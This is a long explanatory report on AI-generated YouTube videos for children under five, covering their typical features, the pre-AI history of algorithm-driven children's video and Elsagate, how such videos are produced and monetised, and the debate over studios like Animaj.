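# AI-generated video for very young children and what platforms owe their viewers

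## What are these videos, and who watches them?

AI-generated videos for very young children are mostly short songs, animal clips and alphabet lessons whose pictures, and often voices and music, come from generative models. "Very young" here means from birth to about five, when most children cannot read a label or judge what is real. Many of the videos come from faceless channels, whose makers stay anonymous and never appear on screen. Critics call the worst of them AI slop, meaning low-quality AI-generated content mass-produced to collect views. Children mostly come across these videos through a recommender, the system that selects and orders the videos on a viewer's screen or plays them automatically. Video services train their recommenders largely on measures of engagement such as clicks, watch time and return visits.

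### A typical clip

One version of "Old MacDonald Had a Farm" is a fair example of the genre. Within four seconds, an egg rolls out of a barn and bursts open in a cloud of rainbows and sparkles, and an animated horse with four legs and two arms comes out. The New York Times found the clip while reviewing more than 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended to young children. The Star reprinted the investigation as *How AI-generated videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed*.

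Jenny Radesky, a developmental behavioural paediatrician at the University of Michigan, analysed this video and several others in the Brookings Institution's *Behind the Screen* (2026), a public webinar. The surprise egg, a device borrowed from toys and children's apps, keeps the child looking to find out what is inside. Sparkles and rainbows catch the eye whether or not anything is happening in the song. The horse's extra arms are an example of what Radesky calls bizarre images, which YouTubers have long put in thumbnails because people find it hard to look away. In another clip, an ice cream cone turns into a baby animal, the animal's parents appear, the mother is pregnant, and then something explodes and ice cream flies everywhere. Radesky classes the making and the mess as vicarious pleasure, the enjoyment of watching something you would like to do yourself. Toy unboxing and slime videos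 offer the same pleasure.

The Times described a video in which a pink elephant, an orange flamingo and other animals perform gymnastics on tightropes beside the letters of the alphabet. Radesky calls such videos "pseudo-educational". The creator can add ABCs or colours at no extra cost and then put "educational" in the title.

None of these features began with AI. For *YouTube Viewing and Content Quality in Toddlers* (2026), Woods, McClure, senior author Radesky and colleagues coded 1,032 videos that two-year-olds had watched. They found vicarious pleasure in 48.6% of the videos and "bedazzling", their name for extraneous effects such as giggles and flashing animations, in 39.1%. A third had shallow educational content, such as characters reciting colours or numbers. Only 16.7% taught in a way that suits toddlers, such as repeating an idea in several settings or asking a question and pausing.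 Creators uploaded about three-quarters of the videos before April 2023, when few people had tools that turn a written prompt into video.

Some makers of AI videos use that history as a defence. Syeda Jaria Hassan, who produces animated animal songs from Sargodha in Pakistan, told the Times that children's television relies heavily on visual effects too. She is right, and the singing tiger in *Daniel Tiger's Neighborhood*, the PBS Kids series that the Times used for comparison, is no more realistic than a horse with arms. But the tiger helps to teach in a way that the horse's arms do not. The programme's songs teach the lesson of the episode, such as how to brush one's teeth, and the tiger pauses for a long time so that the viewer can answer.

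### AI, quality and engagement

People arguing about these videos often conflate where a video came from, how good it is, and whether its maker designed it to hold attention. The word "slop" adds to the confusion because it refers to both origin and quality. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026) notes that the term carries a value judgement and has so far proved hard to define formally. The paper instead describes what slop is typically like. It looks competent but has little substance, takes far less effort to make than the same result would without AI, and is suited to mass production.

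*5 Kinds of "Educational" AI Slop to Watch Out For*, by Carla Engelbrecht, describes a video meant to teach the alphabet. It shows a train ride with the lighting and rich textures of a Pixar film, and a parent glancing at the screen would probably think it a good choice. But the writing on the side of the train is a jumble of letter-like shapes that spell nothing.

Engelbrecht, who has worked for Sesame Street, PBS Kids and Netflix, makes educational videos for children with AI herself. Her rule is that a person must check every frame for accuracy, safety and logic. David Lowenstein, a former PBS Kids executive, made a similar argument at the Brookings Institution webinar, saying that good children's media differs from slop because it is designed around child development, whichever tools its makers use. He suggested using AI to produce a well-researched programme in dozens of languages, or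 to adapt it for children with disabilities. Engelbrecht runs workshops for creators who want to work this way, and Lowenstein advises media companies, so both have some stake in the idea. Neither offered test results from children, though nothing in the method rules out a careful video.

A video can also be bad without any AI-generated pictures. In one alphabet video that Engelbrecht found, which had only 790 views, J is for jelly, and a woman pulls a banknote out of a block of jelly with her teeth. Engelbrecht searched for the image and concluded that it was stock footage that at least one other alphabet video had used. The pictures seem to be real, though automated tools may well have assembled the video.

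The most respected producers also design their programmes to hold attention. Sesame Workshop and PBS Kids test unfinished material on children and change whatever bores or confuses them. Lowenstein thinks a programme needs both learning and engagement, since a perfect lesson teaches nothing if nobody watches it. Unlike slop channels, these producers also measure learning, and they can reject material that holds attention but doesn't teach.

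These distinctions have practical consequences. A filter that removed all AI-generated video would take out Engelbrecht's lessons and leave the jelly in place.

### Where the viewing happens

The main YouTube site and app offer the full catalogue to viewers of all ages. A child there usually starts with one video and reaches others through autoplay. According to YouTube's help page *Autoplay videos*, this feature starts a related video whenever one ends. On Wi-Fi, it can run for four hours before it stops by itself. YouTube turns autoplay off by default for users aged 13 to 17. In a 2024 version of the same page, YouTube stated that it was on by default for adults. A toddler watching on a parent's account gets the parent's setting, so may have less protection from autoplay than a fifteen-year-old.

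Shorts is a feed inside main YouTube. According to *Is YouTube Shorts safe for kids?*, a guide from the parental-control software maker Qustodio, it is an endless series of vertical videos, each up to three minutes long, that viewers swipe through. TikTok works in much the same way. Swiping matters for very young children because it takes no reading or typing.

YouTube Kids is a separate app for children up to 12, with a smaller catalogue and parental controls. Its "Preschool" setting is for ages four and under, and parents can also limit a child to videos they have picked. Autoplay is off by default, but a child can switch it on unless a parent has disabled it. The app does not include the Shorts feed. Some AI video has still appeared in the app. The Times sent YouTube three hyperrealistic examples from it, and the company removed them.

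Parents may also mistake YouTube's "Made for Kids" label for a sign of quality. It marks videos directed at children and grew out of a privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission. Creators label their own uploads under the rules in YouTube's *Set your channel or video's audience*, and YouTube overrides them only in cases of error or abuse. The label switches off personalised advertising, comments, notifications and some other features, and makes YouTube more likely to recommend the video alongside other children's videos. YouTube's *Watching "made for kids" content* warns that the company does not automatically consider such videos appropriate for children. The label also does not qualify a video for YouTube Kids, which the company screens using automated filters, user feedback and human review, according to YouTube's *Frequently asked questions about "made for kids"*.

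Disabling "autoplay on home", one of the features on the list, is less useful than it sounds. The feature plays muted previews as the user scrolls through the home page, according to MacRumors' *How to Disable Autoplaying Videos in the YouTube App's Home Tab*. The list does not include the autoplay that starts another video when one ends.

### How many children watch, and who chooses

The best recent US figures come from Pew Research Center's *How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids* (2025), a survey of 3,054 parents in May 2025. Among parents with a child under two, 62% said the child watches YouTube and 35% said the child watches it daily. For children aged two to four, the shares were 84% and 51%. Growth since 2020 has been fastest among children under two. In 2020, 45% of parents with a child that age said the child watched YouTube, and 24% said the child watched it daily. Daily viewing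 among children aged two to four was 38% that year. In the 2025 survey, only 6% of parents with a child under five said the child uses TikTok.

These are parents' reports of whether a child watches, and Pew did not ask what was playing or for how long. The only figure for time covers all screens, not just YouTube. A census by the charity Common Sense Media, as reported in Motherly's *40% of 2-year-olds now have their own tablet*, put average daily screen use at 1 hour 3 minutes for children under two and 2 hours 8 minutes for those aged two to four. Viewing also varies with income. Across all ages up to 12, 55% of lower-income parents in the Pew survey said their child watched YouTube daily, compared with 40% of upper-income parents.

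Most of this viewing happens on main YouTube, not YouTube Kids. Woods and colleagues recruited 361 two-year-olds in a midwestern US state, and 220 of them watched regularly. Of these, 200 used main YouTube (25 of them alongside YouTube Kids) and 20 used only YouTube Kids. Most watched on a parent's account. The researchers report anecdotally that many of the parents had never heard of YouTube Kids, but they did not count how many. The rate of YouTube viewing in the general population is probably higher than in the sample, because the families were better educated than average and, within the sample, viewing was more common among single parents and parents from ethnic minorities.

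An adult normally picks the first video, often to get something else done. At two, as Woods and colleagues note, parents may still control much of what plays. One choice can also last a long time, since about a third of the videos in their sample were compilations of several songs or episodes, and the longest ran for nearly twelve hours. But once the first video ends, autoplay and the feed supply the next one, and small children soon learn to work the screen themselves. Common Sense Media's *Digital Childhood Starts at Age Two* (2025) reported that 40% of American children have their own tablet by the age of two and 58% by four.

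### How this audience differs from teenagers

Older viewers also watch AI slop, and some enjoy it. Sweta Shah, who chaired the Brookings webinar, said her 18-year-old daughter knew the AI fruit videos on TikTok and found them very funny. Radesky's 16-year-old son calls anything unbelievable "AI slop". Both teenagers recognize AI-generated video when they see it.

Toddlers differ from older viewers first in how they pay attention. Radesky describes how infants in her clinic turn their eyes at once to any new object, then move on to the next. This is useful in a room full of real things. A video that produces a new object every few seconds exploits the same reflex, so the child stares at the screen with little to think about. Woods and colleagues compared the videos two-year-olds watched with their scores on tests of executive function, the skills of holding information in mind, resisting impulses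 and switching between rules. In one test, the child had to wait for a bell before taking a snack. The scores were unrelated to how much bedazzling or vicarious pleasure the child's videos contained. This is weak evidence against the idea that the most distractible toddlers end up with the flashiest videos, because many of the children could not finish the tasks. It also leaves open whether videos capture two-year-olds' attention more easily than teenagers'.

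Very young children also have little experience to check a video against. A child who has seen few horses has little basis for knowing that a horse with arms isn't real. McCall Booth, a developmental psychologist at Georgetown University, told the Times that children raised on realistic but impossible scenes may find fakes harder to spot later on. This is a prediction, as those children are still young. Labels are a more immediate problem, because a notice that a video contains synthetic content doesn't help a child who can't read it.

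Finally, these viewers cannot tell the platform what they think of a video. They don't buy or cancel anything, and Made for Kids videos have no comments section where anyone could object for them. The recommender receives almost nothing from a three-year-old except a record of what played and for how long. A long watch may mean that the child was delighted, transfixed, or had left the room. Complaints have to come from an adult, who may not have been watching. In the Common Sense Media survey, which covers children up to eight, 62% of parents said they watch YouTube with their child at least occasionally, and 17% said the same of TikTok.

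Allison Sims, one of the parents who spoke to the Times, used to put on nursery rhymes from her own YouTube account while she made dinner. Her two-year-old worked out how to scroll through Shorts. Sims later found several disturbing Shorts in the watch history and took the app off the iPad.

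## How was children's video made for algorithms before generative AI?

By 2017, YouTube already carried millions of cheap, near-identical videos for small children, full of surprise eggs, swapped heads and colour lessons that taught very little. People made them with ordinary animation software and sometimes Halloween costumes. They were responding to changes YouTube had made to its service from 2012 onwards.

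### Watch time, autoplay and advertising

Before 2012, YouTube's search and suggestion features favoured videos that attracted clicks, which rewarded misleading thumbnails. In March 2012, YouTube began to favour suggestions that kept people watching, and it later did the same for search. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube explained that a good suggestion should lengthen the whole visit, not just the next view. The company took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they had found, and noted that it would also create more revenue for its partners, the uploaders who share in advertising income. This reasoning assumes that dissatisfied viewers will go and do something else, which a baby in a pushchair with a phone propped in front of it can't do.

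Fortune (2019) reported that critics inside and outside the company blamed the change for rewarding outlandish and offensive videos. A YouTube spokeswoman said the change was meant to reduce clickbait.

YouTube next introduced autoplay, which let a parent pick one video and leave the rest to YouTube instead of choosing each one. The company was testing it on some accounts in December 2014, on by default, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Tests Autoplay Feature For Next-Up Suggested Videos* (2014). In 2015 it turned autoplay on for everyone watching on a desktop computer. Beck, in *Autoplay Is Now The Default For YouTube Videos*, thought the motive was to boost views while Facebook was gaining ground.

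Advertising income gave producers a reason to make these videos. Jay Jeon, a father of two in Southern California who had directed some television commercials, began uploading alphabet and nursery-rhyme cartoons with his wife in 2006, on the channel that became CoComelon. According to Time, the advertising income eventually let him quit his job.

Other producers made money by publishing a large number of videos. In *Something Is Wrong On the Internet*, the writer and artist James Bridle (2017) cites a channel that showed only a pair of hands opening surprise eggs and other toys. Its 4,426 videos had just under 6 billion views, or about 1.3 million each. Little Baby Bum, a nursery-rhyme channel, had 13 billion views from 515 videos, or about 25 million each. Bridle warns that bots inflated such counts, as did toddlers who watched the same videos repeatedly. Even so, the egg channel shows that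 producers could make money from videos with far fewer views than a hit, provided the videos were very cheap to make and they kept releasing more.

### Templates, keywords and borrowed characters

The Finger Family song shows how producers kept costs down. In each verse, the singer asks where one finger is, and the finger answers. A producer needs only a hand, the tune and five characters, and can make another video by swapping five superheroes for five farm animals. Each version has its own search terms. Bridle put the number of versions on YouTube at 17 million or more, without explaining the count.

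Producers packed titles with popular phrases to get their videos into search results, the sidebar and the autoplay queue. The titles weren't written for the children, most of whom couldn't read. One that Bridle found begins "Wrong Heads Disney Wrong Ears Wrong Legs Kids Learn Colors" and continues with Finger Family, the year and nursery rhymes. The video plays the usual song while heads and bodies from Disney's *Aladdin* float about and swap places. Agnes, a little girl from *Despicable Me*, cries when a head lands on the wrong body and cheers when it lands on the right one. The same channel had made many more videos like it, including one with Smurfs and trolls. The channel had only 170 subscribers, but there were thousands of similar channels.

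Larger channels also reused material. Videogyan 3D Rhymes, which had almost five million subscribers, posted several videos a week that Bridle describes as new combinations of stock animations, audio tracks and keywords.

Channels often used characters they didn't own. Some copied episodes of *Peppa Pig*, and others made their own cartoons with a pig that looked like her. This mattered to parents as well as to the copyright owners. Parents could generally trust a familiar character on television because a studio and a broadcaster had checked the programme, but anyone could have made the next Peppa video on YouTube.

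### Bridle's argument

Bridle's essay, which went viral in November 2017, argued that the system itself was producing frightening children's videos, because thousands of producers were recombining whatever ranked well and nobody was checking the results. Newspapers had mostly treated the videos as a failure of moderation, in which a few bad ones slipped past the filters. Bridle compared the producers to sellers who had offered T-shirts with slogans about rape after pairing an unchecked list of verbs with an image generator. The sellers hadn't meant to make those shirts and hadn't noticed they were selling them.

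Bridle argued that careful producers felt this pressure too, writing that "even if you're a human, you have to end up impersonating the machine." Bounce Patrol, an Australian group with professional actors and almost two million subscribers, released about one video a week, and its actors performed Halloween, safari and Batman versions of the Finger Family.

Bridle is more convincing about incentives than about automation. Bridle treats a garbled title as confirmation that software made the video, but a person can paste in a list of keywords, and the people in the Bounce Patrol example worked from such a list. That month, The New York Times traced one channel of counterfeit cartoons to a business in Ho Chi Minh City, where a man said about 100 people were producing them. Bridle also claims that the videos traumatised children, but cites no research on children who had watched them.

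### Elsagate and the 2017 removals

By then, the violent and sexual videos in the genre were known as Elsagate, after the heroine of Disney's *Frozen*. They put Elsa, Spider-Man, Peppa Pig and other popular characters into scenes of injury, injections, pregnancy or cruelty, often behind an innocent-looking thumbnail. In one *Peppa Pig* imitation, which appeared on the first page of Bridle's search results, the kindly dentist who reassures Peppa in the original more or less tortures her. Peppa then turns into a series of Iron Man robots and dances to a song about colours.

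People used the same name for some channels that featured real children. The best known was Toy Freaks, where a father filmed his two daughters in gross-out scenes, some of which showed them vomiting or in pain. It had about 8.5 million subscribers when YouTube closed it in mid-November 2017.

On 22 November, YouTube (2017) announced that it had closed more than 50 channels in a week and removed thousands of videos that might endanger the children in them. It also said that only signed-in adults would be able to watch videos that combined family characters with adult themes. Since June it had withdrawn advertising from about 3.5 million videos that showed such characters behaving violently or offensively.

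Five days later, YouTube gave larger figures in a statement first reported by VICE News. In the previous week it had closed more than 270 accounts, deleted over 150,000 videos and turned off comments on more than 625,000. It had also removed advertisements from more than 50,000 channels and almost 2 million videos that it said were "masquerading as family-friendly content".

Reporters disagreed about what the 150,000 deleted videos were. Montgomery, in *YouTube Has Deleted Hundreds Of Thousands Of Disturbing Kids' Videos*, described exploitative films of children in revealing clothing, distress or abusive situations. An Agence France-Presse report, *Lewd comments cause YouTube to pull videos of children* (2017), said that the videos were innocent and that YouTube deleted them because of sexual comments underneath. On neither account is 150,000 a count of Elsagate cartoons. The cartoons fit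 better among the 2 million videos that lost their advertising, and YouTube did not say that it had taken those down. (A third figure is easy to confuse with these. In December, YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki (2017), reported the removal of over 150,000 videos since June, but for violent extremism.)

The timing of YouTube's mass deletions suggests that advertisers had a good deal to do with them. According to Montgomery, YouTube had known about the exploitative videos since at least September, when a video producer complained to the company. The deletions came after Bridle's essay had spread and while Adidas, Mars and Hewlett-Packard were suspending their advertising.

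### How often would a child have met such a video?

In *Disturbed YouTube for Kids* (2019), Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues tried to measure this about a year after the removals. They took search terms and channels from a Reddit forum about Elsagate, added popular videos from five countries, and followed YouTube's top ten recommendations from each video for up to three steps.

For the first version of the study, three people reviewed each video in a sample of 2,500 and labelled it suitable for children aged one to five, disturbing, restricted (fit only for adults) or irrelevant to toddlers. The "disturbing" label was broad. It covered sexual hints, scary injections and children hitting each other, but also children driving or eating large portions of junk food. The reviewers' agreement was moderate, at 0.57 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

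The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to separate inappropriate videos (disturbing or restricted) from the rest. It used the title, tags, thumbnail, view counts and similar data. These are weak clues, because the makers of disturbing videos copied the titles and tags of harmless ones. In the first version, adding video frames to a four-way classifier made it slightly worse.

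Finally, the researchers simulated a toddler pressing things at random. Their program searched for a children's term, opened one of the top ten results, then chose one of the recommended videos, continuing for ten steps. It repeated this 100 times for each term. The results changed greatly between the first version of the paper and the later one, so any figure from the study should be cited with its version.

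| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's accuracy | 82.8% | 84.3% |
| Videos it classed as inappropriate | 8.6% of 133,806 | 1.05% of 233,337 Elsagate-related videos |
| Ten-step sessions that met at least one | 45%, from harmless-sounding search terms | 3.5%, from Elsagate terms with offensive words removed; 1.3%, from other children's terms |
| Videos labelled disturbing that were offline | 10.6% by January 2019 | 20.5% by May 2019 |

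When bad videos are rare, a classifier with 84.3% accuracy can still produce mostly false warnings. If 10 in every 1,000 videos are inappropriate, and the classifier is right 84.3% of the time about good and bad videos alike, it will catch about 8 of the 10 but also flag about 155 of the 990 harmless ones. Roughly 19 in 20 of its warnings will be false. The first version was vulnerable to this problem, because a classifier that is wrong about 17% of videos could flag 8.6% of a collection that contained no bad videos.

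For the later version, the researchers checked some of the results by hand. Their checks suggest that the classifier missed far more disturbing videos than it wrongly flagged. Of the 338 videos it flagged during the simulated browsing, 84.6% were disturbing. It passed another 176,619 as appropriate, but 1.6% of the 300 that the researchers checked were disturbing. At that rate, the classifier missed about 2,800 disturbing videos and caught fewer than 300.

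The estimate rests on about five videos, so the true number of misses could easily be a third or twice as large. Still, 3.5% looks too low. If 1.6% of all the videos were disturbing and they were evenly spread, about one in seven ten-video sessions would contain at least one. The share was probably lower for ordinary searches, because some of the simulated sessions began with openly offensive terms and the disturbing videos clustered around certain characters. The classifier found disturbing videos in 3.2% of sessions that began with Elsa and Spider-Man, and in 0.5% of those that began with a mixed group of other cartoons.

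In both versions, most of the inappropriate videos appeared near the start of a session, in the search results or soon after. That doesn't fit the popular idea that recommenders lead children step by step towards worse material. But the simulation chose videos at random, which neither real children nor autoplay does, so it is only a rough guide to what any child saw.

### CoComelon and testing by audience data

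CoComelon has a named studio, original characters and no gore, but its makers followed YouTube's numbers just as closely. In 2017 Jeon rebuilt the channel around a toddler called JJ and switched from flat to 3D animation. According to Time, monthly views nearly doubled in two months, to 238 million, and reached 2 billion a year later. Moonbug Entertainment bought Jeon's company in 2020. Moonbug bought children's channels that had already succeeded on YouTube and made them bigger, and it also owned Little Baby Bum.

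Time reported in 2022 that Moonbug released a new episode every Monday, often with a new character, type of music or storyline. Within a few days, a data team in London worked out which parts held the audience, and the writers did more of those and dropped the rest. Richard Hickey, Moonbug's head of creative, said that the YouTube audience "literally tells you whether they want to watch something or not". The core audience was aged one to three, so Moonbug judged what they wanted mostly by how long the video stayed on.

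Moonbug also tested videos on young children to make its shows as attention-grabbing as possible, according to a 2022 New York Times report cited in *‘CoComelon’ turns to UCLA to prove its videos aren’t addictive* (2026). The finished programme has bright colours, rounded corners and a camera at toddler height, and its shots typically change every one to three seconds, as The New Yorker's *SCREEN GRAB* (2024) observed.

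Testing of this kind is older than YouTube. Bridle's *The Great Distractor* (2021) traces the craft of holding small children's attention back through *Teletubbies* to *Sesame Street*. Dimitri Christakis, a researcher at Seattle Children's Research Institute, told Time that *Sesame Street* differs in having a curriculum. He thought CoComelon was designed to make parents think it was educational, with highlighted words and ideas such as left and right that mean little to a child still learning to talk.

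Moonbug's writers used data, but they also sent scripts to educational consultants. They rewrote an episode in which a boy called pacifiers babyish, because some viewers would still be using one. In 2023 the company hired the Center for Scholars and Storytellers, a think tank at UCLA, to review its programmes. The centre's director, Yalda Uhls, recalled several episodes that modelled unsafe behaviour, but called the programmes neither all good nor all bad. Moonbug (2026) has since published the learning principles that came out of this work, including cutting distracting songs and side plots from stories about real-life situations.

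In July 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics could find no research on whether CoComelon helps or harms toddlers, though it noted that experts criticise the show's fast pace and shallow lessons.

### What the removals left in place

YouTube could act against Elsagate because it could describe what was wrong with the videos; a moderator can tell whether a cartoon shows Peppa Pig being tortured. The removals seem to have had some lasting effect. Wired found dozens of grotesque *Minecraft* and *Among Us* animations on main YouTube in 2021, but judged that they were not a direct repeat of Elsagate, partly because the 2017 purge had closed off the more obvious ways of targeting children.

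But about four in five of the videos that Papadamou and colleagues had labelled disturbing were still online in May 2019. This shows how slowly YouTube dealt with the videos that remained after the 2017 purge, but not how much the purge removed, because the labelled videos had already survived it. In the first version of the study, the disturbing videos had been up for more than two years on average.

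Yet another Finger Family video was harder to moderate. It frightened nobody, and if the maker owned or licensed the characters, it broke no obvious rule. A moderator who watched it would find nothing to remove and wouldn't see the thousands of others like it. The recommender still favoured watch time, and uploaders still earned money from advertising, although a 2019 privacy settlement ended personalised advertisements on children's videos. In April 2019 Fortune reported that YouTube was working on a new measure, "quality watch time", but had not settled how it would work. Papadamou and colleagues saw no reason to expect the problem to end by itself. The financial incentive remained, and software was beginning to generate the content.

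## How are the AI videos made, and how do they earn money?

One person can now make a nursery-rhyme video in minutes without animating, singing or filming anything. Monique Hinton, a YouTuber with more than a million followers, demonstrated this in a tutorial described in Bloomberg Law's *YouTube Creators Find a New Consumer for AI Slop* (2025). She asked ChatGPT for "simple, repetitive" lyrics with nonsense words such as "la la", then pasted them into an AI video generator, which produced a reel of smiling children, animals and shapes dancing among balloons and butterflies. The Finger Family producers of 2017 saved money by reusing templates, but they still needed someone to build the original template.

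### From prompt to upload

Hinton's generator did nearly everything at once. Other makers work in stages, and each stage has its own typical mistakes.

The maker starts with a theme and a script, and a language model can supply both. Radesky told the Brookings Institution webinar that YouTubers may work in a trending subject, such as the Olympics, in the hope of appearing in more feeds, which would explain the gymnastic elephant in the alphabet video. The usual mistake at this stage is a line that sounds right but is false. Sullivan's *AI 'Slop' Is Flooding Children's Media. Parents Should Be Very Alarmed* (2026), an investigation for the education news site The 74, cites "Vroom Vroom! Car Ride Song", in which two cartoon children sing, "Red means stop, and green means right."

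A video model then turns a written description of each scene into a clip. If the maker generates the scenes separately, the characters can change between them. In the car song, the boy and girl keep getting new hairstyles and slightly different clothes. Giving the model reference pictures of the characters helps keep them consistent. Engelbrecht suspects that the maker of one alphabet video did this with Google's video model, Veo, because the video's "Teacher Shan" looks the same throughout. Models also make mistakes with lettering, bodies and everyday objects. One breakfast video has a spoon with a scoop at both ends, orange juice that bubbles like dish soap, and walnuts served in their shells.

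The pictures can also contradict the lesson, since a model can generate a cheerful car ride whether or not it shows safe behaviour. The car song opens with the children in the front row of a moving car without seatbelts. The girl then floats alongside a car while the boy sits in what seems to be its bonnet, travelling backwards down a busy street. In later scenes they walk in the middle of the road with cars behind them.

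The voice and music are often synthetic too. Teacher Shan's accent changes from British to American, and then to Australian at "K is for kiwi".

Then the maker, or a program, joins the clips, sound and captions. Mismatches appear at this stage even when each part was acceptable on its own. Sullivan describes a video about vowels that shows consonants, as well as letters that don't match the ones the voice names. In a song about the 50 US states, the voice sings "Louisiana" while the caption reads "Louggisslia". The same video also shows "Conmecticut", "Oklolodia" and "Ribio Island".

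Creators add the thumbnail and title last, and any errors in them may be deliberate. Engelbrecht found videos with "Baby Shark" in the title or tags that had nothing to do with the song. Another channel distorted the colours and stretched the frames of CoComelon's "Wheels on the Bus", presumably to avoid copyright detection, and its version had 3.1 million views.

Finally, software can upload the videos on a schedule. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-GENERATED ALGORITHMIC VIRALITY*, studied 153 TikTok and Instagram accounts that posted AI content at scale. Such accounts had produced more than 80% of the AI imagery the researchers found in the top TikTok search results they checked in Spain, Germany and Poland. The searches covered subjects like health and Donald Trump, so the figure can't be applied to nursery rhymes. But makers of children's videos also use the strategy the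 researchers describe, which is to post a great many videos in the hope that a few will go viral. The researchers call this "brute force", a term they borrow from the news site 404 Media, and compare it to opening a lock by trying every combination.

If nobody watches a video before uploading it, any mistakes from earlier stages stay in it. But a video can be AI-generated without having obvious mistakes. A New York Times investigation reprinted in The Star found that some were seamless enough to fool a casual viewer.

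### Jo Jo Funland

The car song comes from Jo Jo Funland, a channel that opened in August 2025. By March 2026 it had posted more than 10,000 videos, according to Sullivan, while Sesame Street had posted about 3,900 in 20 years on YouTube. Jo Jo Funland averaged about 48 videos a day, around 90 times Sesame Street's rate. The comparison is rough, because Sesame Street mainly makes television programmes, but no team of animators could work at Jo Jo Funland's speed.

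Sierra Boone, who produces *The Naptime Show* for children aged two to six, told Sullivan that her team researches each episode, writes and edits a script, reads it aloud together, places the props, films on a set and edits the result. At several steps in this slower process, someone might notice a mistake such as a missing seatbelt.

Engelbrecht, one of Sullivan's main sources, found worse examples on other channels. In "Learn ABCs at Breakfast", a baby eats a fistful of whole grapes, which can choke an infant. In *I Prototyped a Tool to Detect AI Slop on YouTube Kids Videos*, Engelbrecht traced the video to a channel called Lala Loony TV. Sullivan also lists a baby eating honey, which can cause infant botulism, and a character called Teacher Shan teaching the letter E by eating raw elderberries, which are toxic.

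Some of the false lessons come halfway through a video, so a parent who checks the first few seconds will miss them. A video about the continents, for instance, repeatedly shows a compass with more than four points and unreadable symbols in place of N, S, E and W.

Sullivan's investigation shows that such videos exist and are easy to find, but it doesn't measure how common the dangerous ones are. Engelbrecht was looking for bad videos, and Sullivan did not report what share of each channel's output contained errors. None of the videos Sullivan reviewed were on YouTube Kids. YouTube closed seven channels in response to the story.

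### Who makes them

It is often impossible to tell who makes the videos. The Times found that many of the accounts gave no contact information or other clue to their owners. Boone told Sullivan that some of the videos come from overseas but plenty are made by Americans trying to "make a quick buck". Anonymity is not evidence of AI use, though. Constantin (2026), in *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators*, reported complaints from creators who don't show their faces that YouTube's action against slop was penalising them too.

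Many makers probably learned the method from a tutorial. In early 2025 a popular YouTuber told viewers that AI-generated cartoons for young children were a "huge opportunity" that would make many people millionaires, and that beginners could create them from a simple prompt. Sullivan found that the video had more than 335,000 views. Hinton reportedly said that people could make hundreds of dollars a day. Gizmodo's *YouTubers Are Making AI Slop for Babies* was sceptical, arguing that anyone with a method that lucrative would use it instead of selling courses about it.

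Some people earn money both by posting AI videos and by teaching others to do it. Tang and Wikström, researchers at Queensland University of Technology, interviewed a man they call Xiaonan, who turned to AI videos after an internet company laid him off. He said he had earned more than US$5,500 from TikTok one July. He also charges for access to a chat group where he shares prompts, headlines and hashtags, and sells classes with two partners. Many of his students are housewives. His business is not specifically about children's videos, but it shows that the people posting slop may be looking for a modest second income.

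Syeda Jaria Hassan, the Pakistani creator who defended her visual effects to the Times, is one of the few makers of these videos to have spoken publicly. Before starting her channel, Suno Kids TV, she taught children aged four to eight at a Montessori school. She said that teaching there led her to make videos for children, and that this is now her full-time job. She has more relevant experience than most people selling tutorials. Her background doesn't show whether anyone learns from the videos, but it suggests that at least some makers are interested in children.

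Another defence is that people want to watch the videos, though this is much weaker when the viewer is a two-year-old watching on autoplay. Michigan Public (2025) quoted a creator named Garilao, whose AI videos for a general audience have nearly 500 million views. He used to mind when commenters called the videos slop, but now he thanks them for their engagement.

### Animaj and Google

Professional studios have also started using AI. In August 2026, Moonbug, which owns CoComelon, told its artists to begin experimenting with AI tools, according to gen-ai.news' *Cocomelon's Studio Tells Its Artists to Start Experimenting With AI* (2026). The company promised to keep a "human in the loop".

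Animaj, a studio based in Paris and London, buys established children's characters such as Pocoyo and Maya the Bee and makes new videos about them for YouTube. Gregory Dray, a former YouTube executive, and Sixte de Vauplane founded it in 2022. Its tools turn an artist's sketches into poses for a character and fill in the movement between them. Animaj (2026) says that it can take an episode from idea to release in under five weeks, about four times as fast as ordinary animation, and that its videos reach 242 million viewers a month.

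In March 2026 Animaj announced an investment from Google's AI Futures Fund. Gizmodo's *Google Invests $1 Million in Company That Makes AI YouTube Videos* reports that the sum was $1 million, much less than the €100 million and $85 million Animaj had raised from two other investors. Early access to Google's unreleased models may be worth more to Animaj than the money. De Vauplane expects the models to help Animaj finish a feature film in 18 months instead of up to six years, according to Tubefilter's *Google backs Animaj to make high-quality animated content at record speed* (2026).

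Google has invested in Animaj. The campaign group Fairplay asked Google to stop all such investment in an open letter, *AI-Generated Content for Kids* (2026). Rachel Franz, who runs Fairplay's programme for young children, told Gioino (2026), in *AI ‘slop’ is flooding YouTube Kids*, that YouTube was "essentially investing in harming babies through its purchase of Animaj", though Google did not buy the company.

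The founders replied to their critics in C21Media's *Animaj defends use of AI to make children’s content*. De Vauplane said he shared the criticism of slop, but that journalists were treating studios with real artists and editorial standards like content farms. Dray argued that the farms already exist, and that serious studios can defeat them only by adopting the same tools and setting a higher standard. He said AI does the technical work that used to take 90% of production time, so the artists can concentrate on the story.

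The distinction is fair about production, since a studio that spends five weeks on an episode has time to check it, unlike a channel that posts every half hour. But Dray's claim about defeating the farms is doubtful, because good videos don't stop anyone from uploading bad ones. Animaj also calls its real-time audience data its "creative compass", much as Moonbug does, and neither founder offered evidence of what children learn. Better quality wouldn't satisfy Fairplay either, because it objects to making any videos for babies, who it thinks should have no screen time.

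### What a thousand views are worth

Most of these makers hope to earn a share of YouTube's advertising income, which a channel can receive only after YouTube accepts it into the Partner Program. At least some AI channels for children had been accepted. When the Times sent YouTube five examples, the company suspended all five from the programme.

Videos for children earn less than most. Without personalised advertising, YouTube can match an advertisement only to the subject of the video, and advertisers pay less for that. Channel memberships and paid messages from viewers are also unavailable. The only available figures are weak and come from 商傳媒's *AI兒童卡通掘金潮陷危機 COPPA法規恐讓收益暴減八成* (2026), a Chinese-language article relaying a report by the website Tech Times. The article puts a creator's income per thousand views at $1 to $3 for children's videos and $5 to $15 for adults' videos, without explaining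 where the numbers came from.

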